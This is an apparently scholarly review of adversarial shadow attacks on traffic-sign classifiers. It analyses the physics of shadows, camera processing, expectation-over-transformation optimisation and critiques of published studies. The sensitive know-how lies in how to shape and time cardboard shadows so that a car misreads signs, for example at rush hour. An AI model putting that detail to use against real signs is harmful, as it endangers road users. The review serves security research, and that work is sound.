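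In *Spectral measurement of daylights and surface properties of natural objects in Japan*, Morimoto, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made a cleaner comparison with a white plate. On the roof of a tall building, where nothing nearby obscured the sky, they measured the light the plate reflected in the open and behind a board that blocked the sun. They did this from dawn to dusk on two mostly sunny and two mostly cloudy days. According to a follow-up on human vision, *Human color constancy in cast shadows* (2025) by Morimoto, Sato and colleagues, the light in shade tends to be blue on sunny days, neutral under cloud, and yellow or orange around sunset.

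The follow-up includes a photograph of a pedestrian crossing partly in the shade. The stripes look white along their whole length, but the pixels in the shaded part are dark blue.

Morimoto, Sato and colleagues then measured how well people correct for such differences. They lit a scene with one projector as the sun and a much weaker one as the sky, and asked observers to adjust a patch in the shadow until it looked white. On a scale where 0 means no correction for the colour of the light and 1 means perfect correction, the average was 1.16. Only three people took part, all of them co-authors. Still, the result fits everyday experience and helps explain why a person can read a shaded sign easily. A classifier receives the blue pixels, and whether it can correct for them depends on its training.

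Shade near a road may also be a different blue from shade on an open roof. *Hyperspectral environmental illumination maps* found that outdoor light comes in a wider range of colours than the standard daylight curve covers. If the light also varies with direction, the board's position affects the colour of the shadow. A board that blocks light from the blue sky but not from a sunlit brick wall casts a warmer shadow than one that blocks light from the wall.

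### Soft edges

*VSDiffusion* (Li and Zhang, 2026) describes a shadow in terms of visibility. A point on a surface is in shadow if something blocks the straight line between it and a point of light, and the shadow's edge is where that line goes from clear to blocked. A single point of light therefore gives a perfectly sharp edge, like the one in the digital rule.

The sun appears as a disc about 0.53 degrees wide, so near the shadow's edge the board blocks only part of it. The fully shaded region is the umbra, and the partly shaded band around it is the penumbra. If the sun shines on the sign head-on, the penumbra is about 9 mm wide for each metre between the board and the sign. It is about 28 mm wide at 3 metres and about 9 cm at 10 metres.

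How much this blur matters depends on the resolution of the picture. When software shrinks the image of a 60 cm sign to 32 by 32 pixels, each pixel covers about 19 mm of the sign. A board 1 metre from the sign then casts a shadow with an edge half a pixel wide, so the sharp edge in the simulation is a good approximation. At 10 metres the edge spreads over about five pixels, and an attack that relies on a precise line across a digit may no longer work.

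With distance, the shadow of a narrow shape gets fainter as well as blurrier. A strip of card 5 cm wide casts no full shadow beyond about 5.4 metres, because from there it is too narrow to cover the whole sun. The thin corners of a triangle fade first for the same reason, so the shadow of a distant board is smaller and blunter than the board.

*A+D Net* (2017) models the penumbra by multiplying the direct light by a factor between 0, where the board hides the whole sun, and 1, where it hides none of it. In the middle of the penumbra, a white surface with k = 0.43 in the umbra receives half the direct light and has about 57% of its sunlit luminance. Its lightness there is 80% of the sunlit value, so much of the penumbra looks closer to sunlight than to shade.

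The band can also differ in colour from the rest of the shadow. Ibarra-Arenado and colleagues note that a surface usually reflects a smaller proportion of red in the umbra than in full sun, but that this may not hold in the penumbra, which still gets some sunlight. To deal with this, Le and Samaras leave a five-pixel margin inside the shadow's edge when they fit their colour model, and handle the edge in a separate step.

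### A shadow that moves

The Earth turns a quarter of a degree each minute. When the sun shines on a sign head-on, the shadow of a fixed board moves by about 4 mm a minute for each metre between the board and the sign. A shadow that works only in a precise position will therefore stop working after a while.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could exploit this movement by fixing a board so that its shadow causes errors only at a chosen time, such as the morning rush hour. They tested the idea in a simulation using pictures of eight German speed limit signs, which faced south at a latitude of 45 degrees with the board one metre in front. They used the sun's position to calculate where the shadow would fall at each second from 8:25 to 8:35, aiming for an error at 8:30.

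All eight signs were misread at the planned time, for tens of seconds to several minutes. In the one case described in detail, the classifier misread a 30 km/h sign from 8:28:07 to 8:30:52, first as 80 and then, for the last 46 seconds, as 20.

The simulation's date is not given, though the geometry depends heavily on it. At an equinox, the 8:30 sun at that latitude is about 25 degrees above the horizon and well to the side of a south-facing sign, so its light reaches the sign at about 65 degrees from head-on. The board is only 1 metre in front of the sign, but at that angle the sunlight travels 2.3 metres between them, and the shadow slides sideways at about 17 mm a minute. It would move about 4.6 cm during the 165 seconds of errors on the 30 km/h sign.

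The low angle would blur the shadow as well. Its edges would be 2 to 5 cm wide, depending on their direction, so the blurred band could be as wide as the whole distance over which the attack works. The sign would also receive less than half as much direct light as it would from head-on sun, so the shadow would be lighter. Zhong and colleagues describe changes only in the shadow's position, so a real board would probably work less reliably than their simulation suggests.

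They also expect the attack to repeat at the same time on future days if the weather stays similar. Around the equinoxes, this is unlikely to hold for long. The sun's height at a given time then changes by up to 0.4 degrees a day, which in the geometry just described moves the shadow up or down the sign by more than 2 cm. Within a week, the shadow would be about 16 cm from its planned position. Around the solstices, the sun's path changes much more slowly, so the attack could repeat for longer.

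An attacker could reduce both the drift and the blur by putting the board closer to the sign, but drivers would then be more likely to notice it, and it might block the camera's view. As long as the sun shines on the front of the sign, a flat board can cast exactly the intended triangle, apart from the blur, and its shape can be found by tracing the sun's rays back from the triangle's three corners. It is harder to hold the board in place without its support casting a shadow too.

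### Cloud, several lamps and reflective signs

Cloud weakens the direct light and usually makes the ambient light more important. If thin cloud reduces the sun to half the strength of the ambient light, a white surface in the shade keeps two thirds of its luminance, and k is about 0.85. The published digital tests stopped at 0.70, and Zhong and colleagues say success rates are relatively low above that value. Under thick cloud there is almost no direct light to block, and a board casts only a faint, blurred shadow where it hides part of the sky.

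Several lamps have a similar effect. Zhong and colleagues name multiple light sources as a limitation of their attack. In the equations, if two equally bright lamps shine on a white sign and the board blocks one, the shaded area keeps at least half of its light, which gives a k of about 0.76. With three lamps, k is about 0.85. The board may also block each lamp from a different part of the sign, which produces several pale shadows instead of one dark one.

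A single lamp in a dark place suits the attacker best, because almost no ambient light fills the shadow, so k can be very low. Zhong and colleagues ran their indoor trials this way, with a flashlight in a dark stairwell.

Most road signs are retroreflective, which adds a further complication. Tiny glass beads or prisms in their surface send light back towards its source, so the sign looks bright to a driver whose headlights shine on it. The shadow models described above treat surfaces as matte, scattering light in all directions. Zhong and colleagues list the target's material among the factors that affect k, but did not test its effect.

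In daytime the matte model is probably adequate for most signs. The beads or prisms return sunlight towards the sun, and the car's camera is usually in a different direction, so it receives mainly light that the surface scatters. But when the sun is low and directly behind the car, the sunlit part of the sign may look much brighter than a matte surface would, and a shadow on it may look darker by comparison.

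At night, most of the light a camera receives from a sign comes from the car's headlights. Hsiao and colleagues warn that reflections of these headlights could make a car misread a dimly lit stop sign even without an attacker. But headlights mostly make a shadow attack harder. Suppose a street lamp lights a white sign and a board blocks the lamp's light from part of it. If the sign reflects nine times as much light to the camera from the headlights as from the lamp, the shaded area loses only a tenth of its brightness, and k is about 0.96.

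Blocking the headlights instead would not help much. A car's camera sits close to its headlights, so a board in the beam hides most of its shadow from the camera. The camera would see the board itself covering part of the sign, so this would no longer be a shadow attack.

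## Camera studies: what capture changes and how simulation tries to cover it

When a camera photographs a sign, it sets an exposure, measures the light with some random error, adjusts the colours, compresses the range of brightness and discards detail. These steps can make a shadow look lighter or darker, change its tint or blur its edge. Zhong and colleagues measured how the success of simulated shadows depends on k, but they did not test the steps of capture separately. Most of the evidence on those steps comes from general work on cameras and from attacks with printed patches or projected light, so applying it to shadows is inference.

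Security researchers have paid these steps little attention. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) reviewed 42 security papers on the image processing of autonomous vehicles in *SoK*. They found that much of the work alters either the scene or the model's input and ignores the processing in between. None of the papers explicitly targeted the processing that image sensors do on the chip.

### Exposure, noise and colour

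The camera first sets the exposure, or how much light it collects, usually from the brightness of the scene. A sign fills so little of the frame that a shadow on it barely affects the exposure, and the surroundings matter more. Against a dark row of trees, the camera may use an exposure long enough to push the sunlit part of a white sign past the highest value the sensor can record. That part is recorded at the maximum, while the longer exposure still brightens the shaded part, so the shadow looks paler in the image than it is on the sign.

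Light arrives as separate photons, so every measurement varies randomly. According to *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021), a survey of how cameras process images, this "shot noise" is unavoidable. It grows as the square root of the number of photons, so it is relatively larger in dark areas. If a pixel on the sunlit white part of a sign collects 10,000 photons, the typical error is 100 photons, or 1%. In a shadow with 14% of that light, the same pixel collects 1,400 photons and the error is about 2.7%. A pixel on a black digit in that shadow might collect about 50 photons, with an error of about 14%. Cameras smooth out this noise, but strong smoothing also blurs fine detail such as the edges of digits.

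The camera then adjusts the white balance by estimating the colour of the light and dividing the red, green and blue values by that estimate, so that white surfaces look white. The standard method uses one estimate for the whole picture, so it cannot correct for both yellowish sunlight and bluish skylight. The shaded part of a white sign looks blue if the camera corrects for the sunlight, and the sunlit part looks yellow if it corrects for the shade. A classifier trained on one kind of picture may react differently to the other.

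Kühr and colleagues describe car cameras whose sensors replace the usual mosaic of red, green and blue filters with a repeating pattern of one red pixel and three clear ones. Clear pixels respond to all colours, so such a sensor can pick out red but cannot separate blue from green. The blue tint of shade would largely disappear from its images.

### Why k is not the ratio of light

A sensor's output is roughly proportional to the light that reaches it, up to a maximum, but the values in an image file are not. Sensors typically distinguish 1,024 to 16,384 levels of brightness, while an ordinary file has only 256 per colour, so the camera compresses the range with a tone curve. Part of this curve is a standard "gamma" encoding, which gives more levels to dark tones. Software undoes that part when it converts a picture to LAB. Manufacturers add curves of their own, often to increase contrast,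 and the software can't undo those because it has no information about them.

Many cameras also use local tone mapping, which brightens or darkens each region according to its surroundings. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) reports that most modern image processors do this, especially for high-contrast scenes such as bright outdoor ones. Sunlit signs with shadows on them fit that description. Local tone mapping is meant to keep detail visible in dark areas, so it tends to weaken shadows.

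The value of k that someone measures in a photograph therefore depends on the camera as well as on the light. Take a white sign whose shaded part keeps 14% of its light, and calculate the lightness L that different cameras would record:

| What the camera does | L in the sun | L in the shade | Measured k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard encoding only | 90 | 39 | 0.43 |
| Halves the exposure | 68 | 28 | 0.41 |
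| Doubles the exposure, so the sunlit white hits the maximum | 100 | 53 | 0.53 |
| Adds a moderate contrast curve (light values raised to the power 1.25) | 88 | 30 | 0.34 |
| Doubles the brightness of the shaded area by local tone mapping | 90 | 53 | 0.59 |

The light on the sign is the same in every row, yet k ranges from 0.34 to 0.59. In digital tests on GTSRB-CNN, Zhong and colleagues' attack had a success rate of 93.45% at k = 0.35 and 80.36% at k = 0.60, so the choice of camera could noticeably affect the success rate. Their average k of 0.43, taken from the SBU photographs, also reflects how the cameras processed those photographs.

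Zhong and colleagues measured k from a test shadow before each attack. This works well when the same camera, at similar settings, later films the adversarial shadow. An attacker trying to fool a passing car would not have the car's camera and would have to guess k.

A simulated camera can produce realistic pictures and still be a poor stand-in for the real one when designing attacks. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) altered raw sensor data so that a classifier would make an error after a real image processor had handled the data. It designed the alterations using neural networks that imitated the processor. Two of these imitations produced pictures that looked much like the real processor's output, but attacks designed on one succeeded consistently more often than attacks designed on the other. These attacks made subtle changes to pixels, and a shadow, which is far cruder, probably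 depends less on such details.

### Merged exposures, motion and compression

A scene with both bright sunlight and deep shade can exceed the brightness range that one exposure covers. Cars therefore often use high dynamic range (HDR) sensors, and one common type takes several exposures in quick succession and merges them. The short exposures preserve bright areas and the long ones preserve dark areas. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) cites sensors with exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds.

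Their own experiments show how strongly this processing can change what a model receives. They aimed a pulsing light at a home security camera in a dim room, so that the exposures the camera merged could receive different amounts of extra light. Without added light, the picture's median brightness was 11.2. A steady light raised it to 68.2, but the pulsing light lowered it to 9.0. The effect varied from camera to camera, and even a camera without HDR sometimes produced much darker frames. A shadow in sunlight is steady, so all the exposures record it consistently and it should not cause this failure. The experiments are still relevant to shadows because they show that the brightness of a picture need not follow the brightness of the scene.

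Merging may also affect a shadow more subtly, through motion blur. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h towards a sign 0.76 m wide that is 20 m ahead and 3 m to the side. During a 50-millisecond exposure, the car moves 69 cm, which smears the sign sideways by about 10 cm, or more than four pixels if the sign is 32 pixels wide. During a 0.8-millisecond exposure, the smear is negligible. Since the camera relies more on long exposures for dark areas, the shaded part of a sign could come out blurrier than the sunlit part. The published formula for simulated shadows does not include any such effect.

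Some systems then compress the image before the model receives it. JPEG, the usual method, divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards fine detail in each. A sign 32 pixels wide spans only four blocks in each direction. Performance dropped when *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) added JPEG compression at quality 90, a fairly mild setting, to its simulated camera. Compression would probably damage thin digit strokes more than a shadow, which is a large region with one strong edge.

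### Viewing angle and the final 32 pixels

A sign photographed from 35 degrees off-centre loses 18% of its apparent width. The shadow lies on the sign, so it narrows by the same proportion. Resizing the crop to a square stretches both back to nearly their original shape but can't restore the lost detail. If a detector draws the box a little too wide or too far to one side, the sign and its shadow also shift within the crop.

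Resizing limits how precise a shadow can be. When software shrinks a sign 0.76 m wide to 32 pixels, each pixel covers 760 / 32 ≈ 24 mm of the sign. With a border of 10% on each side, as in GTSRB, the sign spans fewer than 27 pixels and each covers more than 28 mm. A digit stroke 40 mm wide is then less than two pixels across. A 5 mm notch in the edge of a shadow affects only part of a pixel and appears in the resized image as a slight change in grey.

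A sharp shadow edge that falls in the middle of a pixel leaves that pixel halfway between sunlit and shaded, and a soft edge spreads the transition further. This blurring helps someone who casts a real shadow with cardboard, because small errors in the cardboard's outline mostly disappear, but it weakens an attack that depends on exactly where the edge crosses a digit.

At long range, the camera loses detail before any resizing. On the dashboard camera in Linköping University's example, a 0.76 m sign is about 42 pixels across at 30 m and 21 pixels across at 60 m. Each pixel at 60 m covers 36 mm of the sign, and enlarging the image to 32 pixels adds no information. To work at 60 m as well as at 30 m, a shadow therefore has to work on a coarser image.

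### Expectation over transformation

Since an attacker can't know the exact picture that a camera will take, the usual approach is to design the attack for many possible pictures at once. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced this method as expectation over transformation (EOT). Let h be a random change to an image, such as a rotation or a dimming, drawn from a chosen collection H. For a wrong label t, the method looks for the altered image x′ that

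maximises E[log P(t | h(x′))] − λ · E[d(h(x′), h(x))],

where E is the average over random choices of h. The first term rewards confidence in the wrong label across all the changes. In the second, d measures how different the altered image looks from the original x, and λ sets how heavily that counts.

The method worked well on printed objects. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern meant to make a classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, a turtle in two and something else in 16. A baseball meant to pass as an espresso was labelled an espresso in 59 photographs, a baseball in 10 and something else in 31. They acknowledge that nobody can reproduce the full range of physical conditions without a perfect model of the physics, and that they used an approximation.

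Zhong and colleagues adapted the formula to shadows. For a triangle with corners V, they

minimise E[f_true(h(S(x, P, M, k)))] over V, on condition that the top label is wrong,

where S is the shading rule and f_true the confidence in the correct label. A term for visible difference is unnecessary because people may see the shadow. They estimate the average from eleven pictures, the original and ten random variations:

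(f_true(x′) + f_true(h₁(x′)) + … + f_true(h₁₀(x′))) / 11

Each variation combines changes in resolution, brightness, perspective, motion blur and k. Scoring one triangle therefore takes eleven queries instead of one. Once the search has found a triangle that causes a wrong label, a second search maximises the average confidence in that label so that the classifier repeats the error from frame to frame. This matters for a car that combines several frames.

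Varying k at random covers some of the uncertainty about exposure and tone curves, but the published list leaves out sensor noise, white balance, the blue tint and soft edges of real shade, local tone mapping, merged exposures and compression. It also leaves out the shadow's movement across the sign. When the sun shines straight at the sign, the shadow of a board one metre away crosses a 24 mm pixel in about six minutes.

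In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) project infrared patterns that are invisible to people but visible to some cameras. They allowed for misplacement by including shifts of up to five pixels in each direction. They based their other ranges on road conditions: 35 degrees of perspective each way, six degrees of tilt for badly mounted signs, and a minimum sign size of 18 by 18 pixels, because their classifier could not recognize smaller ones.

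Simulating more variations makes the search for an attack harder. Athalye and colleagues found that an attack generally needs a larger alteration to survive more kinds of change. A triangular shadow has only six coordinates to adjust, compared with thousands of pixels in a printed pattern, so for some signs there may be no triangle that works under every condition.

*R-PGA* (2026), a paper on adversarial camouflage, argues that a good average can hide conditions in which the attack fails completely. Suppose one triangle lowers the true label's confidence to 0.1 in ten of the eleven pictures but leaves it at 0.95 in the other, for an average of 0.18. Another triangle lowers it to 0.3 in all eleven, and a wrong label scores higher each time. The search would choose the first triangle because its average is lower, although only the second works in every picture. Ten random variations can also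 miss a condition entirely. A condition that occurs in 5% of real captures would be absent from about 60% of such sets.

### Comparing simulated and real captures

To find out whether simulated variations predict real pictures, researchers have to compare the two from the same viewpoint. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) attached printed patches to seven objects, including three road signs, and took about 305 photographs per scene. They then recreated each viewpoint both by stretching a flat image of the patch and pasting it onto the picture, as EOT does, and by building the patch into a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene.

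Over all viewpoints, the real patches succeeded 45.26% of the time, the pasted ones 51.72% and the reconstructed ones 45.96%. The overall difference between pasted and real patches is fairly small, but at some viewpoints it was large, and in opposite directions. Within one metre and nearly head-on, pasted patches succeeded 50.02% of the time, compared with 62.57% for real ones. At the same distance but more than 45 degrees to the side, the rates were 59.85% for pasted patches and 0.19% for real ones. The reconstruction overestimated success at long range. Beyond three metres and nearly head-on, its rate was 42.17%, compared with 24.70% for real patches.

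Patches sometimes work even at steep angles. Real patches seen from one to three metres away, at more than 45 degrees, succeeded 66.89% of the time. The test used only seven objects, though, so a few of them could account for this result.

Yuan and Zhang also tested which simulated variations made an attack more robust. Geometric changes, such as perspective and scale, helped most. Patches optimised only for blur, noise and compression, or only for lower camera resolution, almost never succeeded from other viewpoints. This suggests that the perspective changes included in the shadow version of EOT matter more than the noise and compression it leaves out. But the evaluation used reconstructed scenes and did not vary lighting or shadows, so it provides little evidence about white balance or tone mapping, which affect a shadow more directly.

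Zimmer and colleagues compared real and simulated lighting more closely. They photographed signs with and without an infrared lamp and ran their search on these photos and on images with simulated infrared light. The search succeeded on all the photos but on only 88% to 94% of the simulated images, so the simulation underestimated the attack's success rate.

The same design would work for shadows. With the camera settings fixed, a researcher could photograph a sign once in full sun and once entirely in the shade of a board, then fill any triangle in the first photograph with pixels from the second. The simulated shadow would have the right darkness and tint for that camera on every part of the sign, without k. It would lack only the soft edge and any processing that depends on the shadow's shape.

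*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), a study of printed patterns seen from above, concludes that its physical sample was too small to reveal a gap between simulated and real success rates. The simulated rate was 12.1%, and the physical tests could only show that the real rate was at most 13.3%.

### Matching the data to the camera

Another way to narrow the gap is to make the digital pictures resemble those of a particular camera. *REAP* (2022), a collection for testing patches on photographs of real signs, stores geometry and lighting adjustments for each sign. Software uses them to tilt the patch and change its brightness to fit the photograph.

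D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, matched the training data as well. They took background pictures with a small test car's camera, removed the lens distortion, pasted in GTSRB signs of similar brightness and put the distortion back. They trained two detectors on the result, one for designing patches and a smaller one to run on the car. Then they printed patches that resembled natural images, fixed them to a stop sign and recorded the detector's confidence for 15 seconds per arrangement, with the car standing still. They also tried plain white and black squares. The table gives the change in confidence for the largest patches, averaged over three positions on the sign.

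| Distance | Confidence, clean sign | White square | Black square | Three optimised patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.36 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.24 | −0.26 | −0.29 to −0.31 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.04 to −0.15 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.04 to −0.11 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.00 to −0.01 |

Close up, the optimised patches did better than the plain squares, but only by 0.03 to 0.13. The black square beat all three optimised patches at 0.60 m, and the white square did at 0.90 m. Much of the effect therefore came from covering part of the sign. The squares serve as a control, as a randomly placed shadow would in a shadow study, and without them the optimised patches would have looked more effective than they were.

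D'Urso and colleagues did not run the same physical test with a detector and patches based on ordinary GTSRB pictures, so their experiment does not show how much the matched data helped. They also report changes in confidence rather than how often the detector missed the sign. A shadow study could start by matching the lens and average brightness, but it would also need to match the tone curve and white balance, which determine how dark and how blue the shadow looks.

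### Searching with the real camera

An attacker can avoid simulating the camera by using a real one during the search. Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025), in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, attacked models that estimate distance from a single picture. They tried to make an object in a one-twelfth-scale model room seem to vanish. They projected a pattern of light onto the object, photographed it, ran the depth model on the photograph and used the result to choose the next patterns.

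They compared this with a search in a simulator. The simulated search found a pattern that made the right half of a locker disappear, but the effect was much weaker when they projected the pattern in the model room. The search with real photographs found a pattern that worked in the room about as well as the simulated one had worked in simulation. The comparison used a single object and a different task from reading signs, so it shows that a gap between simulation and the real room can arise and that real captures can close it, but not how large the gap would be for shadows.

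Taking real photographs is slow. That search ran for 800 rounds of 31 patterns, or 24,800 photographs. At one per second, it would take almost seven hours, during which the sun moves more than 100 degrees. A shadow search should need far fewer photographs (about a hundred on average in the digital tests) because it adjusts only six coordinates, while the projected pattern had roughly 8,000 to 11,000 adjustable values.

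Zhong and colleagues ran their search on edited images. Using photographs instead would mean moving or recutting the cardboard for every triangle. Indoors, a projector could be faster. Kusakabe and colleagues note that projected light can only brighten a surface, but in a dark room a projector can light the whole sign except for one triangle, leaving that area in shadow. A computer can then move the triangle between photographs.

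## Edited photographs and sequences: shadows painted into digital copies

A simpler approach is to photograph a sign outdoors and add the shadow later in software. The viewpoint and daylight are real, but the shadow is calculated. The tests on LISA and GTSRB did this with single small crops. Later studies used street photographs and the whole series of frames a car records as it approaches a sign.

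Yuan and Zhang describe the alternatives to edited photographs for adversarial attacks in general. APRICOT is a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in natural scenes, so both the patches and the photographs of them are real. In driving simulators such as CARLA, everything is artificial, but the researcher controls the camera position, the weather and the traffic. Edited photographs fall between the two because they show a real scene with a digital shadow.

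### Five signs from Street View

Researchers can edit Google Street View pictures of real signs without going near the signs. In *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim and Szefer (2025) pasted computer-generated snowballs onto such pictures.

The same two researchers also tried the shadow attack on Street View pictures of five signs. LISA-CNN misread all five, with 77.57% to 93.51% confidence in the wrong label. It labelled the stop, merge and turn right signs as pedestrian crossings, the pedestrian crossing as a merge sign, and the yield sign as turn right. It was similarly confident, at 68.30% to 94.85%, on 15 older, unaltered photographs of the same signs, all of which it labelled correctly.

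The attack darkens only pixels inside the mask, so the mask must mark which pixels belong to the sign. In GTSRB, every crop frames the sign in much the same way, so one template for each sign shape could serve for many pictures. In a street photograph, the sign can be anywhere, at any size and angle, so each photograph needs its own mask.

In the snowball study, Etim describes software that makes these masks automatically from contours. It converts the photograph to greyscale, blurs it to reduce noise and marks the places where brightness changes sharply. It then joins broken edges into continuous outlines, picks the largest and fills it in.

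The largest outline isn't always the sign's. A lorry or a shop window may have a larger one, and a pale sign against a bright sky may have no complete outline. If the mask misses part of the sign, the shadow takes on the mask's faulty outline, which is a shape that a triangular board would not cast.

A person can easily check every mask in five pictures, but larger collections need more work. For *REAP*, an algorithm proposed annotations for 14,651 signs in 8,433 photographs, and people inspected each annotation and corrected the errors by hand.

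### Would the same shadows work on the real signs?

The two researchers conclude that someone could alter real signs in the same way. Their experiment does not show whether this is possible, because they did not cast a shadow on any of the five signs.

A cast shadow requires direct sunlight, which may not reach the front of those signs. The photograph often shows whether it does, because on a sunny day the shadows of posts and trees show where the sun is. Researchers could check this and exclude pictures in which the painted shadow would be impossible.

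The shadow would also have to work in more than one picture. Zhong and colleagues added steps for this purpose on real signs, but a search on a single photograph includes none of them.

The older photographs show how much the network's confidence can vary with ordinary changes in how a sign is photographed. LISA-CNN recognised the yield sign with 86.86% confidence in a picture from August 2022 but only 68.30% in one from November 2020, although nobody had attacked either. The two researchers collected these pictures for a defence that compares a sign with its past appearance, but they could also be used to test the attack. Software could paint each shadow at the same place on the sign in all the older photographs, and the network's labels would show whether the attack still works when the light, camera and viewpoint change.

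That test would require converting the triangular shadow's corners from pixels to positions on the sign, so that the shadow could be transferred to another photograph or to the real sign. A search on one photograph can ignore the sign's tilt, because a triangle on a flat sign still looks like a triangle from an angle.

The high confidence in the wrong labels counts in the attack's favour. If a wrong label scores at least 77.57%, the right one scores at most 22.43%, so a slight change in the picture is less likely to reverse the result than if the scores were nearly equal. But confidence on one image file doesn't measure whether the attack would still work when a camera photographs the sign, and five signs are a very small sample. An attack that worked on only 55% of signs would still succeed on all five in about one in 20 tests of five signs.

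Snowballs fooled the same network almost as reliably as shadows did. Etim tried nine snowballs on each of five signs and found a position that caused an error in all but two of the 45 combinations, both on the yield sign. With all nine snowballs, the network labeled the merge sign "pedestrian crossing" with over 96% confidence, as it had with the shadow. The network may therefore tend to mistake the merge sign for a pedestrian crossing sign whenever something covers or darkens part of it.

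Etim calls the snowballs a physical attack, although software added all of them to the images. Readers therefore have to check how each study produced its images, because "physical" may describe only what an attacker could do in principle.

### Thirty frames of one approach

A single photograph can't show whether an error lasts while a car approaches. To test this, MohajerAnsari and colleagues used 1,306 GTSRB sequences, each containing 30 frames of one sign. They trained their version of GTSRB-CNN on 85% of the sequences and attacked the other 15%, which should be about 196. The exact number is unclear because their published percentages do not all correspond to whole numbers out of 195, 196 or 197.

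Software cropped each frame tightly to the sign and resized the crop to 128 by 128 pixels. It then added a shadow with the same shape and opacity to all 30 frames. An opacity of α corresponds to k = 1 − α. The search could choose an opacity from 0.1 to 0.7, so k ranged from 0.9, which is barely visible, to 0.3, which is very dark. The success rates combine all these shadows, and the search had no penalty for choosing the darkest ones.

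The shadow was either a triangle or a four-sided shape. Each triangle started with one corner above the centre of the picture and two below it, to resemble the shadow of a roadside structure or part of a vehicle. Each four-sided shape started with one corner in each quarter of the picture.

The genetic algorithm applied each candidate shadow to the whole sequence, scored the results and produced the next generation from the better half. The search ended early if a shadow caused enough misread frames.

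One part of the score depended on the classifier's confidence in the true label. The other measured how much the shadow changed a separate vision transformer's attention map, which shows the regions that most influence that network. MohajerAnsari and colleagues had fine-tuned this transformer on the same signs. The weight λ was 0.5 with the attention term and 0 without it.

An attack on a sequence counts as successful if at least a set number of its 30 frames get a wrong label. The sequence-level attack success rate is the share of sequences attacked successfully.

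| Misread frames required | Triangle, λ = 0 | Triangle, λ = 0.5 | Four sides, λ = 0 | Four sides, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 30 | 65.7% | 84.2% | 70.4% | 87.5% |
| 27 of 30 | 50.6% | 64.2% | 55.1% | 68.3% |
| 29 of 30 | 40.4% | 52.3% | 45.5% | 56.9% |

The success rate depends heavily on the threshold. With triangles and the attention term, the attack caused at least 17 misread frames in 84.2% of sequences, but at least 29 in only 52.3%. In roughly a third of the sequences, it therefore caused misreadings through most of the approach but in fewer than 29 frames. This difference matters for cars with the kind of sign memory that Wang, Xie and colleagues found.

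With 17 misread frames, a vote across the frames might still give the correct label, because the metric counts any wrong label as a misreading and the wrong label can change from frame to frame. If nine frames are read as 80, eight as 20 and the remaining 13 correctly as 30, the correct label has the most votes. It could not have the most votes if 29 frames were misread.

The network's errors on unaltered images explain little of the attack's success. It labelled 97.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, so it misread an average of about 0.8 frames per sequence. However these errors were distributed, fewer than 5% of sequences would have 17 or more misread frames without a shadow.

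These sequences come from real drives, so the changes in distance, angle and blur are real, which is an advantage over random variations of a single picture. But software adds the shadow only after resizing the crop. If a distant sign was originally 21 pixels wide, each of those pixels covers about six in the enlarged crop, and a shadow drawn at the new size can have a sharper edge than anything else in the picture. MohajerAnsari and colleagues soften the edge and add motion blur, but a real lens and sensor would blur the sign and its shadow together.

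### A shadow that grows on the sign

Although the shape and opacity stay fixed, the shadow's size does not. MohajerAnsari and colleagues multiply its dimensions in frame t by

s(t) = 0.6 + 0.4 · (t − 1) / 29,

using the limits of 0.6 and 1.0 that they give as an example. The shadow therefore starts at 60% of its final width, which is 36% of its final area. They intend this to represent the changing distance to the sign.

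In an uncropped video, the shadow and the sign grow by the same factor as the car approaches. Cropping and resizing keep the sign at a constant size, so a real shadow on it should also stay constant, but the formula adds the growth a second time.

The result resembles a shadow that spreads across the sign during the approach. If the software scales the triangle about the centre of the crop and one corner ends up 40 pixels from that centre, the corner is 24 pixels away in the first frame. On a sign 60 cm wide, the corner moves 7.5 cm. GTSRB's camera took 25 frames a second, so 30 consecutive frames last 1.2 seconds. Even if the frames cover several seconds, the shadow of a fixed board would hardly change in that time.

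The growing shadow could bias the success rates in either direction. The smaller shadow in the early frames darkens less of the sign, which probably makes those frames harder to attack. But in some frames, the growing shadow may cover a critical part of a digit that a shadow of constant size would miss. A researcher could check by setting both limits to 1.0 and repeating the search.

### A sign error in the printed formula

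The formula that MohajerAnsari and colleagues print for their score also appears to contain an error. The total to minimise is the average over all frames of

L = L_cls − λ · L_attn,

where L_attn is the change in the attention map. In the printed algorithm, L_cls is 1 − p, and p is the classifier's confidence in the true label.

A shadow that leaves p at 0.9 has an L_cls of 0.1, and one that lowers p to 0.6 has an L_cls of 0.4. The algorithm keeps the candidates with the lowest totals, so without the attention term it would prefer the first shadow, which does less harm. The attention term has the correct sign, because a larger disturbance lowers the total. Maximising the total instead would correct L_cls but reverse the attention term. Replacing 1 − p with p would make both terms work as intended.

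A separate definition of L_cls in the paper uses 1 − p when the classifier labels the frame correctly and p when it doesn't. This still rewards high confidence in the correct label for each frame until the attack succeeds on it.

A printing error is the most likely explanation, since the text describes the search both as minimising the total and as aiming to maximise the joint loss. The success rates can't confirm this, because even a program with the wrong sign would sometimes succeed. The first generation of shadows is random, and the search stops as soon as any candidate reaches the threshold.

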